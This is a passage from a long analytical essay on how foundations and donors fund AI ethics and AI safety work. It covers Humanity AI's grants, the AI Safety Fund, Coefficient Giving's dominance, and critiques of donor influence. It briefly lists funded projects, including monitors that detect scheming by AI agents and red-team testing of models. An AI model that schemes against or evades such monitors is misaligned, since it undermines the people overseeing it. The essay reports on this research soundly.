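A grant for AI ethics directly reduces the money available for AI safety, or the reverse, only when the same budget covers both. Most budgets don't. Coefficient Giving's AI staff don't normally choose between funding a laboratory and funding a lawsuit over hiring software, and a Ford programme officer with a civil rights budget has few laboratories to consider.

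Suppose a foundation spends its entire AI budget of $5 million a year on ethics groups, then decides to give $1 million to a safety laboratory. If the grant comes from the AI budget, the ethics groups lose $1 million unless the trustees enlarge that budget. If it comes from the foundation's science programme, the ethics groups lose nothing, though a biologist may lose funding. The fact that a foundation funds both kinds of work is therefore weak evidence that its safety grants reduce its ethics funding.

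A funder can keep separate budgets for different kinds of work. For June 2025, the *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, lists $8.3 million under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" for an AI security programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It also lists $600,000 under "Abundance & Growth" for a New Jersey group's legal work on housing. A smaller grant to the think tank would probably not have meant a larger one for the housing lawyers.

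"Funding both" can also mean any of three arrangements. A *shared funder* has grantees in each camp, who may never meet. A *mixed grantee* is a single organisation that works on both kinds of harm, whoever pays for it. A *joint project* gives people a task that requires both kinds of work, such as drafting rules that cover biased decisions as well as loss of control. Shared funders are the most common and the easiest to announce, but only a joint project requires anyone to work differently.

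### The $200 million of November 2023

Ten foundations announced a joint AI initiative on 1 November 2023. Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society and the Kapor Foundation had already funded accountability work or public interest technology. The others were the Democracy Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Wallace Global Fund and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. They adopted five priorities that Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, had set out that day: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for the public good, helping workers, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and developing international rules.

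Each foundation kept its own money and agreed to align its grants with the five priorities, according to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, although The Chronicle of Philanthropy had the foundations "pool" the $200 million. Much of the money wasn't new, though people usually call it a pledge. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the members as "already investing" more than $200 million, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* also describes the sum as money invested. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that the members had not yet said how much more they would spend. Ford's phrase "collectively contributing" could include some new grants.

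Some, and perhaps all, of the $200 million therefore predated the announcement. This weakens the argument that the 2023 alarm about extinction helped ethics groups raise money, because the largest sum cited as evidence may reflect earlier decisions by foundations.

The initiative spanned the two fields less than its wording suggested. Ford promised to address "existing harms and emerging challenges together" and listed national and international security among the things AI threatened. One priority included "interpretability", which safety researchers use to mean working out how a model reaches its answers, but the projects Ford described under it were to hold companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias and to study monopoly in the technology industry. Ford named no recipients, so outsiders can't check whether any safety group received money.

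### The AI Safety Fund

A few days earlier, in October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had announced an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. The forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic partners put more than $10 million into it. The forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* names the partners as the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Later notices list Schmidt Sciences, one of Schmidt's organisations, in his place.

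Packard was therefore in both groups, and it is the only foundation that has since also joined Humanity AI. The Forum does not say how much each donor gave. If all eight had paid equally, Packard would have contributed about $1.25 million, but the companies may well have paid more.

The fund's rules left ethics researchers little to apply for. Its main purpose was to develop ways of testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. In 2024 it gave its first grants to researchers it had approached. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. That excludes most of the software the ethics camp studies, such as a court's risk score or a landlord's screening program. A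 study of racial bias in a popular chatbot might have met the rule, but the fund's stated priorities were "safety-critical risks" and ways to reduce them.

The second round had 11 grantees, who shared more than $5 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists their projects:

- Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and FAR.AI is measuring how far models' defences lag behind attackers.
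- The California Institute of Technology and the company Faculty AI are working on biological threats, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm.
- Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights and the University of Illinois are studying cyberattacks and cybersecurity.
- The University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI are studying how to supervise or regulate many AI agents at once.
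- FutureHouse is writing benchmarks for AI that designs scientific experiments.

All 11 projects fall on the safety side, although FutureHouse's arguably belongs to neither camp. The fund had also asked for proposals on synthetic content, which could have included the deepfakes that worry both camps, but none of the 11 titles mentions it. Packard and McGovern added ordinary foundation money to the fund but did not widen its subject. A foundation that joins a pooled fund usually has to accept its rules, and these came from an industry body interested in testing its members' most advanced models.

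### Packard, McGovern, Schmidt and Ford

Packard has also funded safety work directly. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI's risks. The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, already had funding from Open Philanthropy, whose *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists two grants totalling $1,167,513. Packard has supplied about 28% of the two funders' combined total. Its grants make the Forum less reliant on Moskovitz and Tuna's money, but they pay for meetings that safety donors already thought worthwhile.

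Packard also classified these grants differently, putting the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Ethics groups are likely to apply to a programme on democracy and rights, so the 2026 grant, of $150,000, is a rare documented case in which money for safety probably came from a budget that could have paid for ethics.

McGovern funds both kinds of work on a larger scale, though most of its AI money helps charities use the technology. In one set of awards, it gave $550,000 to the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford and $1 million to a fund for public interest technology, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI*. The same set included $300,000 for a Stanford centre, partly to expand its Ethics and Society Review, which asks researchers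 to consider the harm their projects could do. McGovern's ethics grantees and the AI Safety Fund's researchers worked on separate tasks.

Schmidt's AI2050 programme comes closer to funding both camps from a single budget. Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy started it in 2022 with $125 million for five years. It funds researchers whose work is "typically hard to fund but socially beneficial", according to its website, as quoted in the Observer. Its list of hard problems includes keeping very capable AI under control, spreading AI's economic benefits and widening access to it. A fellowship for someone working on control therefore leaves one fewer for someone working on unequal access. But fellowships go to individual researchers, so campaigning organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League are not competing for them.

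Schmidt's other recent AI giving leans more clearly towards safety. Besides the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences backs the Alignment Project, a British government programme that funds research on making AI systems act as their designers intend. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. It has since raised the total to £27 million and announced 60 grants.

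Omidyar's Luminate, Hewlett and Knight had funded a small amount of AI safety work before 2021, through the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's grant to GovAI. MacArthur's technology programme also covers national security.

The Ford Foundation funded the clearest joint project. In November 2023 it approved $200,000 over two years for the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the foundation's *Institute for Advanced Study Louis Bamberger and Mrs Felix Fuld Foundation*, the grant was for developing policy frameworks that address "near- and long-term harms" and meet the public's need for safety and for respect for civil rights. The group can't simply split into two teams, because one set of rules has to cover both kinds of harm. But at $100,000 a year, the grant was a fifth of what MacArthur gave DAIR each year in 2021 and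 2022.

### Safety donors and present harms

Donors in the safety camp have funded some work on present harms, though the amounts are small compared with their other giving. Tallinn goes furthest, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Shapira, one of the fund's recommenders for 2026, reports in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that the round was to distribute $20 million to $40 million through the same three tracks as in 2024. The fairness track was meant to fund ways to resist monopoly in AI, give the global majority more power over the technology and use AI to help people who lack power. Most of the ethics camp would recognise these aims, although using AI to help people falls partly outside both camps' concerns.

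If the fairness recommenders direct about 12% of the money, as they did in 2024, they will have between $2.4 million and $4.8 million to give. Tallinn funds all three tracks, so in this case the safety camp bears the direct cost of fairness grants, which use money the main track could have spent on extinction risk.

The Future of Life Institute announced 16 grants in July 2024 for research on AI and human problems. *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI* (2024) lists one to Surafel Tilahun of Addis Ababa Science and Technology University, to study AI's effect on health outcomes, and another to Patrick Owoche of Kibabii University in Kenya, to study AI's role in reducing deaths in childbirth. Both projects concern people living now, but a study of how AI could improve maternity care is closer to philanthropy that uses AI as a tool than to research on discrimination.

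Coefficient Giving's nearest equivalent is a 2026 call for projects on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. It offered between $10 million and $30 million in total, with single grants of under $100,000 to $10 million, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). It invited proposals for research, new institutions, policy work or practical projects to improve health and economic outcomes. Holden Karnofsky had given job losses and inequality a lower priority in 2016, so the call shows some change of mind. It still concerns the effects of AI that doesn't yet exist, and even $30 million is less than 3% of what the organisation expects to commit to AI safety, security and field-building this year. The title suggests the money comes from the health side of its portfolio, in which case an economist studying automation is competing for funding with malaria net programmes rather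 than AI safety laboratories.

### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is the largest attempt to bring foundations together on AI, and its members said from the start that it would cover security. They launched it on 14 October 2025, promising $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair it. Six of its ten members had taken part in the 2023 initiative: Omidyar, MacArthur, Ford, Kapor, Mozilla and Packard. The other four are the Mellon and Doris Duke foundations, which support the arts and humanities; the Lumina Foundation, which works on education; and the Siegel Family Endowment, which funds work on technology and society. Because the membership overlaps, adding the 2023 initiative's $200 million to Humanity AI's $500 million may count some grants twice.

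The five areas are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of them. Mellon could meet this requirement by protecting artists' copyright, and Lumina by helping colleges decide how to use AI. Both would be reasonable grants, but neither would do much for a group that investigates police software. Security would receive $20 million a year if the members divided the money evenly among the areas, but they are not required to do so.

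"Security" had several meanings. The MacArthur Foundation gave the examples of driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending, and biased lending is one of the ethics camp's oldest subjects. MacArthur also mentioned public worries about national security. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) refers to risks in "critical sectors like climate and energy", and an Associated Press report carried by The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the security work as "defending personal security". None of these descriptions includes loss of control or AI-designed weapons, so the heading alone is little evidence that the coalition intended to fund the safety camp.

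#### Pooled and aligned money

Humanity AI's members put part of their contributions into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, and the coalition awards grants from it jointly. Members give the rest individually, choosing their own recipients within the five areas, and call this aligned grantmaking. The $18 million that the coalition announced from the pool in May 2026 is 3.6% of the $500 million.

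The pool is a single budget, so a safety group that won $500,000 from it would leave that much less for other applicants. Aligned grants come from ten separate budgets, so if Packard gave more to the Safe AI Forum, Ford would still have the same sum for DAIR. Aligned grants are also the harder part of the total to check, because the launch announcements give no test for telling a new grant from one the member would have made anyway.

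The company-linked OpenAI Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 community nonprofits on 1 October 2026, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). That is nearly three times what Humanity AI's pool had announced.

#### The first grants

Reports of the May 2026 grants differ on how many organisations received money. The Ford Foundation's release gives the total as 12 and lists ten recipients of $500,000 each. The Mellon Foundation's version lists only nine, omitting the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. The other two of the 12 are Data & Society, which leads the $3 million AI Civics project, and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America. Ten grants of $500,000 plus the $3 million add up to the announced $8 million.

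The last column of the table is a judgement based mainly on the purposes the coalition published.

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government | Ethics |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights and liberties | Ethics |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms | Ethics |
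| DAIR | $500,000 | Community-driven research | Ethics |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding the technology industry accountable for its economic effects | Ethics |
| Data & Society, with the Digital Public Library of America | $3 million | AI Civics, public discussion of AI in libraries | Ethics, with a library partner |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Analysis of major AI issues facing the US and the world | Possibly both |
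| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | A meeting ground for researchers, companies, civil society and the media | Both |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art, technology and collective memory | Neither |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and supporting journalists who report on AI | Neither |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges and universities adopting AI | Neither |

About $5.5 million went to the ethics camp, $1 million to organisations that could serve both, and $1.5 million to others. None went to an organisation that mainly works on loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Some of the labels are debatable. The Pulitzer Center's reporters investigate companies much as *The Markup* does, and counting the Center in the ethics camp would raise the ethics total to $6 million but leave the safety total at zero.

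This is unsurprising given the members' reasons for the grants. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, the endowment's president, Katy Knight, calls AI's future a democratic challenge and rejects the idea that engineers can solve it as a technical problem. Most safety donors think much of it is technical, so they fund laboratories. A funder who shares Knight's view has little reason to spend a limited pool of money on Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving already supports.

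#### The open call

On 10 September 2026 the coalition opened applications for the remaining $10 million, with a deadline of 21 October. Its executive director, Beth Goldberg, invited the communities living with AI's consequences "to set the agenda". According to Humanity AI (2026), projects must concern education, labour and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. This excludes security and democracy, the two areas in which a safety group would have had the best chance.

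Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* requires that the people most affected by AI define a project's goals and lead its work. For example, a union might write enforceable standards for AI at work, or teachers might hold an assembly to set rules for their schools. Grants run from $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, so the coalition could make between ten and about 130 awards. Lead organisations must be American charities. The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools or promote particular ones, and projects that are only research. The rule against research-only projects would exclude a purely academic study of bias and most technical safety work.

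The call accepts technical proposals if a community shapes them, including audits that check whether AI systems work as intended. A safety evaluator could plausibly partner with a union or a school and apply for a joint project. But the call gives priority to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, over models that companies keep to themselves. Richards and colleagues expected rules for the two kinds of risk to conflict over open release, and a funder can't adopt one rule on it that suits both camps.

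### How much the money crosses

The two main pools have 23 named recipients, 12 on Humanity AI's list and 11 in the AI Safety Fund's second round. Seventeen fall clearly or fairly clearly in one camp, six in ethics and 11 in safety. Two could serve both camps, and four belong to neither. Each pool has funded only one of the two camps, even though Packard contributed to the AI Safety Fund and is a member of Humanity AI. The grants are similar in size, at $500,000 for most of Humanity AI's and an average of roughly $450,000 for the fund's.

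There is little sign that shared funders changed anyone's work. Humanity AI chose organisations that it said had "already established" their ability to shape the debate, and paid most of them to continue their existing work. The AI Safety Fund gave Apollo Research and FAR.AI money for the kind of testing they already did. The Partnership on AI, the clearest mixed grantee, was bringing companies, academics and campaigners together long before Humanity AI existed, and the Frontier Model Forum had named it as a partner in 2023.

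AI Civics probably did change what Data & Society does, since organising public meetings in libraries is very different from writing reports. But the project connects an ethics institute with librarians, not with AI safety researchers. Ford's grant to the Princeton working group is the better test of whether money can bring the two camps together, because its purpose required people to consider near- and long-term harms in the same document. Some members might have met without the grant, though, and Ford's record gives the grant's purpose but not its results.

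The effects may be greater inside foundations than among their grantees. Packard's staff now have a safety grant in the same programme as their democracy and rights grants, and whoever decides whether to renew it will have to compare it with them. The grant is $150,000, equal to the largest award in the open call's lowest tier, so if it directly took money from ethics work, the loss was about one small community project.

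## When a field depends on a few donors

Most ethics and safety groups rely on donors who fund only their side. A field depends on a donor when losing that donor would force it to change its work. Two signs of this are the donor's share of the field's income and how much of the loss others would cover. Suppose an institute spends $4 million a year and gets $3 million of it from one foundation. If the foundation leaves and others offer $2.5 million, the institute loses a few posts. If they offer $500,000, it has to dismiss most of its staff.

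Donors don't always have power over the organizations that depend on them. Vitalik Buterin, for example, has no power over the Future of Life Institute because he can't take back his gift.

When a field depends on a donor, that donor can shape its research in three ways. The donor can choose to fund people who already agree with it. Researchers may alter their plans to win or keep a grant. The donor can also stop funding a line of work, which then ends. The results look much the same to outsiders, because in each case the field's work matches its donors' interests, so they need other evidence to tell the three apart.

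| Mechanism | Evidence that would show it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Grantees held the donor's views before the grant, and the donor rejected equally able people who held others | Funders, who rarely publish rejected applications |
| Adjustment | The same researchers changed their plans after learning what the donor wanted | Researchers, in early drafts and their own accounts |
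| Withdrawal | Work stopped after the donor left, while similar groups that kept their funding carried on | Anyone who can read grant records and tax returns |

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving supplies most philanthropic money for AI safety. Its share depends on how much other funders gave, so the table uses a low and a high estimate of their giving. For 2024, the low estimate comes from McAleese's tally of published charitable grants, and the high estimate adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund giving that he left out. For 2025, the low estimate covers only that fund's AI recommendations, and the high estimate adds roughly $100 million from smaller funders, some of which is counted twice.

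| Year | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | All other charitable funders | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $24–46 million | 79–87% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $29–129 million | 73–92% |

The largest donor's share was probably around four-fifths in both years, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show whether it rose or fell. It was lower in 2022, when FTX announced between 19% and 27% of the year's safety funding and Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund supplied the rest. FTX's collapse therefore removed the second-largest donor and made the field more dependent on the largest. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026 and the other funders together give twice their high estimate for 2025, its share will still be about 80%.

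Newcomers to the field have few places to apply for funding. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians who want to work on the subject, lists four funders: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and UK AISI, a government body. Some funders with separate names also share money, as Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund have done.

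Nobody has totalled ethics funding, so no comparable share is available for that camp, but individual organisations give some idea of how concentrated it is. Ford and MacArthur supplied 54% of DAIR's initial funding. DAIR's largest recorded grants since then come from the same two foundations and from Humanity AI, to which both belong. The ethics camp has more large donors than the safety camp, but pooling reduces the number of separate funding decisions. A group that Humanity AI turns down loses its chance at the pooled money of ten foundations and must try their individual programmes instead.

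### Gebru's argument about priorities

Less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Timnit Gebru published the best-known argument that donors steer AI research. In the *Wired* article *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), she wrote that effective altruism was "driving the research agenda" in AI and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

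She began with the donors, a handful of very rich men, including Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the investor Peter Thiel, who had put large sums into AI through or alongside a movement she described as overwhelmingly white and male. But these donors had no common programme. Moskovitz's staff were looking for ways to prevent accidents. Thiel was MIRI's lead donor, and he became DeepMind's first investor after Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders, according to Campos and Schiff.

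Gebru then argued that "research priorities follow the funding". This is plausible as a general rule, but the same pattern would appear if funding followed priorities. Open Philanthropy gave money to MIRI because MIRI already worked on the problem that interested the funder. The best evidence that funding shapes priorities is the National Science Foundation's safety programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to create with $5 million and which was announced a few months after Gebru's essay. Her rule must also apply to DAIR, whose donors had social justice aims.

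She then argued that money given for safety had helped to build the systems she considered dangerous. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI's nonprofit supports this claim, as do the early stakes that Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried took in Anthropic. But she treated grants and investments as the same kind of money, and most safety grantees don't build large models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since invested far more in AI companies, for commercial reasons.

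Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written with Gebru, argued in a podcast discussion hosted by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of a bundle of utopian ideas that includes effective altruism. On this view, the profit motive explains only part of their origin. But the argument is about what the founders believed, and it could be true even if no donor had ever steered a researcher.

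Few of Gebru's critics denied her final premise, that AI systems already harm marginalised people. Defenders of effective altruism objected instead that a donor's stake in an AI company doesn't prove that the research he funded served that stake. Gebru had a good case that a small group had the means to steer AI research, but finding out whether it did also requires looking at how researchers came to take the money.

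### Whom the donors choose

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors examined how people enter the AI safety community and what keeps it together. They began with the projects that FTX's Future Fund had chosen, because they expected its money to strengthen a community that was already close-knit. They then studied the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classifies their method as ethnography, the observation and description of a community's practices. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that these practices reinforce one another and have produced an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

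Ahmed explained in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that forum members post research without peer review and build on each other's work quickly. The community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which helps insiders move fast but makes it harder for outsiders to check a claim. Ahmed also told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to omit or play down a project's links to effective altruism. If this is common, students and officials may not realise whose programme they have joined.

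Fellowships and career advice bring people into the field. Ahmed described a path from student groups through boot camps and fellowships to jobs at AI companies, with the careers charity 80,000 Hours listing vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, called this a funnel. He said, without giving a source, that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

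Prize competitions attract people who would never write a grant application, but the donor sets the question and the judges decide what counts as a good answer. Ahmed and colleagues treat these competitions as one of the practices that sustain the community.

Two competitions also show donors paying people to disagree with them. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. The next year, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for considerations that could alter its estimates of when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which skilled forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI well below the figure that specialists gave. That grant suggests it wanted more than agreement. Still, Open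 Philanthropy judged its contest itself after considering outside judges, and one of its staff expected most entries to come from people who already shared its basic outlook.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues is better evidence that donors select people than that they convert them. Ahmed kept meeting people who wore effective altruist clothing and said they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. FTX's money also reached computer science professors, who used it to take time off teaching and, she said, treated it as an ordinary grant without asking about the donor's aims. Neither group had to change its beliefs to benefit. A donor can enlarge one school of thought without persuading anybody, by paying for the places where like-minded people meet.

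Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics camp in depth, so they can't say whether it is any less close-knit than the safety camp. Ahmed has held a position at the AI Now Institute, one of the ethics camp's main organisations. That camp has its own vocabulary, fellowships and conference, FAccT, which a foundation grant helped to grow.

People who know the safety camp well disagree about how closed it is. Campos and Schiff repeat the criticism that it is a "near-monoculture" and attribute this partly to its roots in one online subculture. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers have built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. A reader replied to Transformer that most scholars from the MATS fellowship publish at mainstream conferences and that MATS sponsors one of the largest.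 The reply is fair on publishing, but researchers who publish widely can still get their training and salaries from a single donor.

Ford, MacArthur and Open Society also selected people, but by different criteria. They aimed to reduce inequality, make the justice system fairer and hold power to account, so they looked for scholars whose work started from the people a system harms. An engineer who wanted to make face recognition more accurate, and had no view on whether the police should use it, would have been a poor fit. Humanity AI has now made this preference a requirement in its open call, which funds only projects that affected communities lead.

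The evidence that donors choose grantees who already agree with them is about equally good for AI ethics and AI safety. In both fields, donors say what they are looking for and many grantees held compatible views beforehand, but nobody outside the foundations can see which applicants were rejected. The one clear difference is that at least one safety donor has offered a prize for arguments against its own premises, and no ethics foundation appears to have done so.

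### Writing for the funder

Adjustment is harder to document, because researchers who shape a proposal to suit a donor seldom say so. The best account from the safety camp comes from a man who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for rules on advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund all turned the group down, and recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund didn't back it either. In 2025 he published some of the replies. In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and gave no scores or benchmarks. He wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he would have either declined the job or redirected the group towards their targets.

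He blamed the way safety funders choose grants. Before moving into AI, he had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants, in which judges scored applications against a published scale and applicants could see their scores. He found no formal scoring criteria behind most safety grants for policy work. He also found nobody on the staff of the five biggest institutional safety funders who had made grants at a traditional foundation. By his count, staff with a research background outnumbered those with a background in political advocacy by four to one. He thought this explained why the field paid for three policy researchers for every advocate.

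A rejected applicant has obvious reasons to find fault. Open Philanthropy did publish the considerations it weighs, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, and its rejection letter explained that few donors will give to lobbying organisations because such gifts get worse tax treatment. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told the applicant that no functioning fund used formal criteria. That is wrong about government and many foundations, but it does describe hits-based giving. The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and support those whose average is high enough. The threshold was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. The scores make the managers' opinions easier to compare, but applicants still can't tell what would score above the threshold.

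The replies also suggest that funders rely on the same few people for advice. One recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that they knew little about Washington and mostly deferred to people who did. If the other funders consulted the same people, four refusals could amount to one or two independent judgements. Applicants who don't know the criteria will probably adjust too, by copying whoever won a grant last time.

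A second donor can free a group from dependence on the first. MIRI had general support from Open Philanthropy, and in 2021 it also received almost $20 million in cryptocurrency from other donors. It later began campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI, which goes well beyond anything in Open Philanthropy's published case for funding the field. MIRI might have done so anyway, but the extra money made it easier.

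In the ethics camp the pressure comes mostly from renewals. Ford and MacArthur made eight grants of known length to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR between 2021 and 2023, and five of them lasted two years. If an institute with a two-year grant needs six months to hire a researcher, it will have only a year of work to show when its director applies for renewal around month 18, which is necessary because foundations can take months to decide. A three-year study of tenants rejected by screening software won't have results by then, but a report on the software's vendors will. A careful director therefore chooses the report, even if neither the director nor the programme officer mentions anyone's politics.

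Both camps receive short grants. Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, for example, run for two and three years. Grant size probably matters more than length, because a group with tens of millions of dollars can assign a few people to work its funder didn't ask for, which a group with five researchers usually can't do.

In her *Guardian* article, Gebru describes this pressure first-hand when she worries about antagonising funders. General support doesn't remove it. When MacArthur gave Upturn general support, it still listed the work it expected.

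The only survey that bears on whether researchers adjust their work to funding covers both camps together. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about why the field does so little research on human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. The researchers agreed that such work was valuable, though technical researchers valued it less than others did. They named lack of time, money and access to participants as the main barriers. This is consistent with researchers choosing cheaper projects than the ones they think the field needs. But 71% of them worked in universities, where salaries and costs often come from other sources, and the study didn't ask whether a particular donor had changed anyone's plans. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference of the International Association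 for Safe and Ethical AI, which the Future of Life Institute has helped to fund.

Both camps offer little except testimony, mostly from people with reason to complain, as evidence that researchers adjust their plans to suit funders. A better test would compare researchers' plans before and after a funder published a call for proposals. Universities keep old drafts and could run this test for their own staff.

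### When a donor leaves

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, would stop funding a handful of areas that had received less than 5% of its yearly grants. These included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and support for the rationalist community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Moskovitz said in an online discussion that such grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, in addition to costing money. Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend work in these areas, but they had to find another donor to pay for it.

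The withdrawal took few dollars from AI safety, but its effect on some recipients was large. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the forum where much safety research first appears. By the end of 2024 it was asking the public for about $3 million to cover the next year. Its supporters and Tallinn's fund kept it running, partly replacing the lost money. The study of possible AI experience had fewer alternative donors, because hardly any other foundation considered it a serious subject. A withdrawal most affects the areas of a field whose ideas are least popular, and effective altruist donors had claimed to be especially willing to fund those areas.

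Ethics funders have left areas too, usually when a programme ended or a foundation changed its leaders. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative closed in 2022 without leaving its grantees a network of their own. In 2023, as George Soros handed control to his son Alexander, Open Society announced plans to cut at least 40% of its staff. It had helped to launch DAIR in 2021 and joined the ten foundations' AI initiative in autumn 2023, but it is not a member of Humanity AI. It may still make AI grants alone, but a foundation can become less important to a field without announcing that it has left.

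Political pressure is a newer threat, and it falls mainly on the ethics camp's donors. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to propose investigations of diversity programmes, with foundations holding assets of $500 million or more among the possible targets. That May the House of Representatives voted to raise the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped the increase. If Ford's $16 billion endowment earned 8% in a year, the increase would have raised its tax bill from about $18 million to $128 million. That extra $110 million is more than all ten members of Humanity AI together have promised to spend on AI in an average year. In August Trump called for racketeering charges against George and Alexander Soros, and in September Vice-President JD Vance publicly attacked both Ford and Open Society.

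The ethics funders have not visibly retreated from AI. MacArthur responded to the government's cuts by raising its spending to at least 6% of its assets for two years. It also joined Ford in launching Humanity AI a few weeks after Vance's remarks. Pressure could still change which grants they make. A programme officer may prefer a project on "AI and workers" to the same project described as work on racial bias, and applicants who hear about this may rename their work. There is no public evidence of how often that happens.

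Losing Coefficient Giving would hurt the safety camp much more than losing any one foundation would hurt the ethics camp. If Coefficient Giving cut its expected 2026 commitments by a fifth, the safety camp would lose $200 million, about seven times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for AI in 2025. Humanity AI's ten members, on the ethics side, have promised about $100 million a year between them. If they divide that evenly, at $10 million each, the other nine could replace a departing member by giving 11% more. But a new tax or a federal investigation could hit several of the ethics camp's foundations in the same year.

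## Money from the industry being studied

If researchers find that a hiring program rejects qualified Black applicants, the company that sells the program may lose customers, while the Ford Foundation's income stays the same. Ford may hope for such a finding, given its aims, and researchers who depend on Ford may know that. But AI companies that pay for research on AI have a financial conflict of interest that foundations mostly don't.

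A fortune held in AI shares raises the same problem less directly. Suppose a donor keeps $10 billion in one AI company and gives $5 million to a group that tests its models. The group reports a serious fault, and the shares fall by 5%. The donor has lost $500 million, a hundred times the grant. Endowed foundations own shares too, but they spread their money widely. If the Ford Foundation had 2% of its $16 billion in the same company, it would lose $16 million, a thousandth of its endowment. The donor may be willing to bear the loss, and may have paid for the tests to learn about faults. The group still has to decide how prominently to publicise the fault, knowing what it will cost the person who pays its staff.

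### The Grey Hoodie Project

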